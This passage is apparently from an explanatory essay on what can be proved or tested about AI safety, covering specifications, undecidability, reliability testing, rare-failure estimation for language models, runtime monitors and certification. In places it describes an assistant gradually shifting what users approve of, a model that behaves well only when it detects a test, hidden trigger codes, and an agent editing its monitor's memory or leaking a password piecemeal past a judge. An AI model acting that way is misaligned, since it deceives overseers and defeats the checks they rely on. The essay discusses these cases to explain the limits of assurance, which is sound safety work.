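An AI that influences the people who judge it is harder to deal with. Suppose the specification requires users to approve of an assistant's advice. The assistant could meet this requirement by gradually changing what users approve of, and a proof that it met the specification would still be valid. Großmann's argument is therefore strongest against the idea of verifying, once and for all, that an AI is aligned with human values.

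### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple originally led. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part would develop a language for writing models and specifications and a platform for checking proofs. A second would use advanced AI to help experts model complex real-world systems, and a third would apply the results.

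In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the plan had changed because general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it made more sense to expand the toolkit than to develop specialised AI to use it. ARIA cancelled the second part of the programme, according to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In 2026, ARIA shifted the main focus of the third part to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The new plan, *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, describes open-source tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly and on a large scale.

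ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that the original plan to model the world failed. The new plan still includes research into modelling more kinds of systems. But specifications are comparatively easy to write for cybersecurity, and Tegmark and Omohundro had also suggested starting there.

### Which obstacle is the tighter limit?

An oracle that correctly answered every question about how programs behave could tell a hospital whether its drug pump's software would ever order more than 2 mg, but not whether 2 mg was safe for the next patient. So even a perfect verifier would not solve the specification problem. Undecidability is a separate problem that arises even when the specification is as clear as "Never output the word *fire*".

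A more detailed world model can also bring undecidability back. Suppose an AI emails the code of a Turing machine $T$ to a customer, whose computer runs it and opens the gates of a dam if $T$ halts. The AI's own program is trivial. But if the model describes the customer's computer exactly, except that it treats memory as unlimited, then predicting whether the email will cause a flood requires determining whether $T$ halts. A cruder model, in which the customer's computer might do anything, makes the question easy to decide, but the verifier would then reject the AI even when $T$ never halts.

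Undecidability is arguably the more fundamental limit, because mathematicians have proved it and no future discovery can remove it. It matters most to someone who has to judge arbitrary code written by strangers. Developers can often avoid it by choosing designs that are easier to verify. Finding the proofs is also becoming much easier. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. For ordinary software, deciding what to prove is becoming harder than finding the proof.

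Large neural networks are still hard to verify, mainly because of their size and complexity. "Never output this password" is a clear specification, but current tools cannot prove that a language model with billions of parameters meets it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are too messy.

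Developers can instead put a small, verified program around the network, such as a filter that deletes the password from every answer. It is easy to prove that the filter does this. But the network could still reveal the password by spelling it backwards or hinting at it, and to prove that it doesn't, someone would have to specify which answers count as revealing it.

At present, our ability to prove that a capable AI will not harm people is therefore limited more by specification and world modelling than by undecidability. A better theorem prover cannot help until someone has written down what to prove. Unlike undecidability, though, this limit may ease, since no theorem rules out much better specifications and models.

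Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two drafts give different results. For example, one draft for the pump might limit the dose per hour and another the total amount of the drug in the body. An AI could point out that a patient with failing kidneys would be safe under the first draft but not the second. A doctor would still have to decide which limits the patient needs.

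## What can those who certify AI systems establish in practice?

No certifier can truthfully promise a single test that can be applied to any system, always finishes, and is always right about what the system will do. Most real assurances are weaker. Some tests are right about most but not all programs, and others only set an upper bound on how often a system fails. A monitor can also stop a system just before it does something forbidden, even if nobody could have predicted the action.

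### Deciding halting for most programs

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proved that an algorithm can decide whether a machine will halt for almost all Turing machines of one common type. These machines have a tape with a left end, and they stop working if the head moves off it. "Almost all" means that the share of *n*-state machines the algorithm can handle approaches 100% as *n* increases.

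The algorithm runs a machine for at most *n* steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off the tape before entering any state twice. This nearly always happens if we fill in the machine's table at random. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, each instruction it reaches is equally likely to move the head left or right, as if decided by a coin toss. Among machines with a very large number of states, half fall off at the first step and about 92% within 100 steps. A machine that falls off never reaches its halting state, so the algorithm can correctly report that it doesn't halt.

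Nearly all the machines the algorithm classifies therefore crash before doing anything useful. The proof doesn't work for a tape infinite in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open. They also warn that such results can depend on trivial choices. For example, if we count every text with a syntax error as a C++ program that does nothing, then almost every C++ program does nothing.

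*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem "almost decidable" if an algorithm can settle it on a decidable set of cases whose share of the total approaches 100%. Whether halting is almost decidable depends on how the programming language encodes programs. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++. If the first half of a SpaciousC++ program is all spaces, it runs like a C++ program, and otherwise it halts immediately. A tester that checks for the spaces can tell that almost every program halts. But anyone can convert a C++ program into SpaciousC++ by adding spaces, so the new language still includes every C++ program whose halting is hard to decide.

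In other languages the hard programs never become rare. This happens if, for every program, a fixed share of all sufficiently long programs halt on exactly the same inputs. The usual halting proof constructs, for any tester, a program that does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester fails on that program and on every program that halts on the same inputs, and these make up a fixed share of all long programs. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, whose work Valmari surveys, found a stronger result for a similar class of languages. Every tester that always answers yes or no exceeds the same minimum error rate at infinitely many program lengths. Valmari could not determine whether C++ belongs to this class.

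Calude and Stay took running time into account in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*. A simple count conveys part of the idea. There are $2^N$ programs of $N$ bits, so they can halt at no more than $2^N$ different times. Therefore, any of these programs halt at fewer than one in a million of the first $2^{N+20}$ steps. According to *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012), the result shows that the density of possible stopping times falls quickly. Calude and Dumitrescu later used probability distributions over running times to build algorithms that run a program for a limited time and, if it has not stopped, classify it as never halting, with a stated probability of error.

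That probability depends on the chosen distribution. Valmari points out that Calude and Stay's bound on programs that halt late holds simply because their weighting makes late times rare. Even when late stopping times are rare, a particular program isn't necessarily unlikely to stop late, since every program still running might halt at one of those times.

Certifiers can conclude little from these results about an AI system that a developer submits for approval, because the developer did not choose it at random from all programs of the same length. Useful programs may be a vanishingly small share of the total, so a tester could be right about almost all programs but wrong about every useful one. An attacker who knows the test can also choose a program from the minority it gets wrong.

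### How many tests are enough?

Testing the system itself avoids this problem, because the result concerns that system and not programs in general. Suppose that it fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that $n$ runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is below 5%, we can reject that value of $p$, because a clean record would then be surprising. The largest value that we cannot reject satisfies

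$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without that complication can rule out rates above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

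To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. If each run takes an AI agent an hour, that is 342 years of running time, or about four months for a thousand copies running in parallel. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no further failures, to show the same thing.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a report cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, such a rate would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

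"95% confident" describes the test, not the chance that the system is good enough. A system that fails exactly once in a million runs will pass the test 5% of the time. If a developer retrains such a system 20 times without improving it, and tests each version afresh, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. The certifier therefore needs to know about the versions that failed.

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Aviation regulators, for example, commonly allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood,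 in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability people can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli also examined a common remedy, running several separately written programs and comparing their answers. If their failures are unrelated, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But checking by experiment that the failures are unrelated would again take an enormous number of tests. The assumption is especially doubtful if one language model checks another that learned from much the same text.

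### When a clean record misleads

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use, and repeating the same prompts does not enlarge that sample. Suppose a laboratory picks 1,000 prompts at random and runs each 3,000 times without a failure. It has completed three million runs but tried only 1,000 prompts. The system could still fail every time on 0.3% of prompts, because a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of those prompts 5% of the time.

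Attackers don't choose prompts at random. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a particular 20-character code. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the code, so the measured failure rate may be correct for ordinary use, but once somebody publishes the code, anyone can make the model fail every time.

A developer can also change the conditions by giving the model a new tool, updating its weights or offering it to different users. Earlier test results are then no longer a sample of what the system will do. They may still be useful evidence, but someone has to argue, on grounds other than the test statistics, that the change doesn't matter.

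A model that recognises tests is the hardest case. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise, its failure rate in tests is zero, so more tests of the same kind will not expose the problem. This is a practical form of Agarwal's point that an aligned and a misaligned system can behave identically on every input a tester tries. Testers can make their tests look more like real use, but they cannot tell from the $3/n$ rule whether they have succeeded.

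### Estimating rare failures

When a failure is rare but not zero, researchers can sometimes estimate its probability with far fewer runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

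Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid taking so many samples. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, then sampled answers from that version. To correct for the change, they counted each harmful answer $x$ as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives that answer and $q(x)$ is the probability that the unsafe version gives it.

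For example, suppose one harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 2 in the unsafe version. Each such answer from the unsafe version counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 250 of every 500 samples will be this answer, and together they add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size from 500 samples, and their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

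The estimate is correct on average, but it can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces. Suppose that half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version gives only once in a million samples. A test with 500 samples will almost certainly miss these answers, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In about one in 2,000 such tests, one of these answers will turn up and count as 50 failures, making the estimate about 1,000 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and describes an attempt to build a version of the model that avoids it.

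Liu and colleagues start many answers with the original model instead of an unsafe version. They pause at intervals and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. They copy those that seem most likely to fail, drop some of the others, and adjust how much each answer counts to compensate. If 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem most likely to fail, they could replace these 10 with 500 copies that together still count as 1% of the total. If five of the copies end in a harmful answer, and nothing else does, the estimate is 1% of 5/500, or 1 in 10,000. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average.

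Some other methods fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested estimators on small transformers with one, two or four layers, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophes may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but someone who needs to avoid false alarms may not.

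Most of these methods estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. Testers have to extrapolate to draw conclusions about untested prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt in a test set was to produce a bad answer. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and used it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor on this curve for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the worst prompt has a probability of $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$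 for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60, for 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to delay a release, but they are much weaker than a guarantee. They also depend on the later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, which an attacker can prevent.

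### Stopping a run before a forbidden step

A certifier can sometimes do better by adding a monitor to the system. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine $T$ whether *HaltHarm* will do harm, but a monitor can run the program and stop it just before it calls *HarmHumans()*, without knowing in advance whether $T$ halts.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor of this kind could enforce. The monitor has to evaluate each run by what has happened so far, so it can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes definite at a particular step, after which nothing can undo it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property.

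Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a second state, and it ends the run if the program then tries to send a message. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however complicated the program is.

A monitor cannot enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive a service, because the service might still come later. A ban on revealing secret information is also hard to enforce. Whether an answer reveals a secret can depend on what the program would have answered if the secret had been different, and a monitor can check only the run that actually happened. The monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program has read the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

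In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitors with tests that accept or reject a program before it runs. They showed that monitors can enforce some policies that no such test can decide. One such policy is that a program must never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will do so is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor only has to check each step before it happens.

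They also described a method that requires neither prediction nor monitoring. Suppose an operator wants to hide a file's existence from a program. Deciding whether the program would behave differently if the file were absent is harder than the halting problem. The operator can instead change the program so that every list of files it receives omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it.

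A monitor works only if it has enough control over the system:

- **It must see every relevant action.** A ban on sending messages fails if the program has a way of sending them that the monitor's designers overlooked.
- **The system must not be able to tamper with it.** An agent that can edit the monitor's memory can make it forget that the agent has read a file.
- **Stopping must prevent the harm.** Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time, so it cannot guarantee a response within a number of seconds. Stopping the program that controls Fox's bus would not stop the bus.

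The monitor must also act early enough to prevent a violation. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back by force. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. To prevent two programs from using it at once, the monitor would have to determine at that moment whether the first program will ever use it again, which is undecidable. If the monitor waits until the first program uses the resource again, it acts too late to prevent the conflict.

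The same difficulty arises with the AI whose emailed code might open a dam. The monitor can't intervene after the email is sent, so it must first either predict what the code will do or block emails that contain code. Monitors avoid undecidability when the forbidden event is an action they can intercept, but not when it is a distant consequence of such an action.

### The output mask

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes using the judge $J$ as a simple monitor for a model's outputs. If the judge accepts an output, the user receives it. If not, the mask replaces it with a prepared output that the judge accepts.

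The resulting system's output always passes the judge's check, whatever the model computes, and the proof has only two cases. This guarantee requires the model to always finish, since otherwise there may be no output to check, but a time limit can ensure that. The judge must also finish, and each input must have at least one acceptable output. For many systems, "I can't help with that" would be acceptable.

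The mask guarantees only that every answer passes the judge's check. If the judge checks that a number lies between 0 and 1, the number is certain to lie in that range. But dangerous advice may still get through if the judge is a neural network trained to recognise it, because the network can make mistakes. Under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt or answer, because a sender can disguise some of them as harmless.

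According to the paper, a judge defined for a single output guarantees nothing about what happens when an agent runs the model in a loop. For example, an agent could reveal a password one letter at a time, and a judge that sees only one letter would approve each message. The judge would need a record of earlier outputs, like the monitor that records whether the program has read a file.

### What do laws and standards ask for?

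The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to identify risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must test the systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. The Act does not require a formal proof that a system is safe.

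Providers can meet these requirements because they can set a threshold, run the tests and document the result without a decision procedure for harm. The Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, which makes sense because a test result applies only to the version tested. But passing a threshold means little unless the tests resemble the system's actual use.

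ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a company can hold that certificate without anyone having established how a particular model behaves. Older standards for safety-critical software give proof a larger role. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends formal methods most strongly at its highest safety level, and a supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C allows formal proofs to replace some tests. Formal methods are better suited to software with a precise specification than to a large neural network.

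A more flexible approach is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and the UK AI Security Institute has promoted them for advanced AI. In 2024, researchers from the institute and elsewhere published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to make cyberattacks much more dangerous. A developer using the template identifies ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses tasks to represent each one, and presents evidence that the model fails them.

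A safety case can include a proof, but it doesn't have to, and any step in its argument can be wrong. The test tasks may leave out a kind of attack, or the model may fail them because the testers did not give it good enough instructions. The safety case makes the assumptions behind each step explicit, so critics can dispute them one by one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It recommends several layers of safeguards because any one may fail. Neither the report nor the Act relies on a proof that a general-purpose model is safe.

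### A truthful certificate

A certificate can combine a proof about one property with test results about another, as long as it keeps the two separate. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer 100,000 customer emails a day. The assistant can pay refunds, but only through a small program that enforces a fixed budget, like the spending program described earlier. The shop also wants to know how often the assistant's replies reveal another customer's address.

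| | Refunds | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **System and version** | Payment program 1.3, with any AI model | Assistant 4.2, with the model weights, instructions and tools listed in the appendix |
| **Property** | Total refunds never exceed €10,000 | A reply reveals another customer's address less than once in a million emails |
| **Inputs** | Every possible sequence of emails and model outputs | Emails like those the shop received in June |
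| **Method** | Formal proof, checked by two independent programs | 3 million emails chosen at random from June's, with no failures |
| **Assumptions** | The compiler and hardware work correctly, and the assistant has no other way to pay | Future emails resemble June's, the assistant does not behave differently in tests, and the checking software recognises every address |
| **Remaining risk** | The assistant may pay the wrong people, up to the full budget | At 95% confidence, up to about one failure every ten days, and more if someone attacks the system |

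As with the earlier spending program, the left-hand column remains valid if the shop replaces the AI model. The right-hand column becomes invalid, because even a small change to the weights produces a system that nobody has tested. The right-hand column would also become invalid if the shop began to accept emails from the public in another country, or if somebody found a way to make the assistant reveal addresses on request.

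The certificate does not describe the assistant as "safe" or "aligned". To extend it to rude replies or bad advice, someone would first have to define them well enough for a program or a panel of people to recognise, and then repeat the work.
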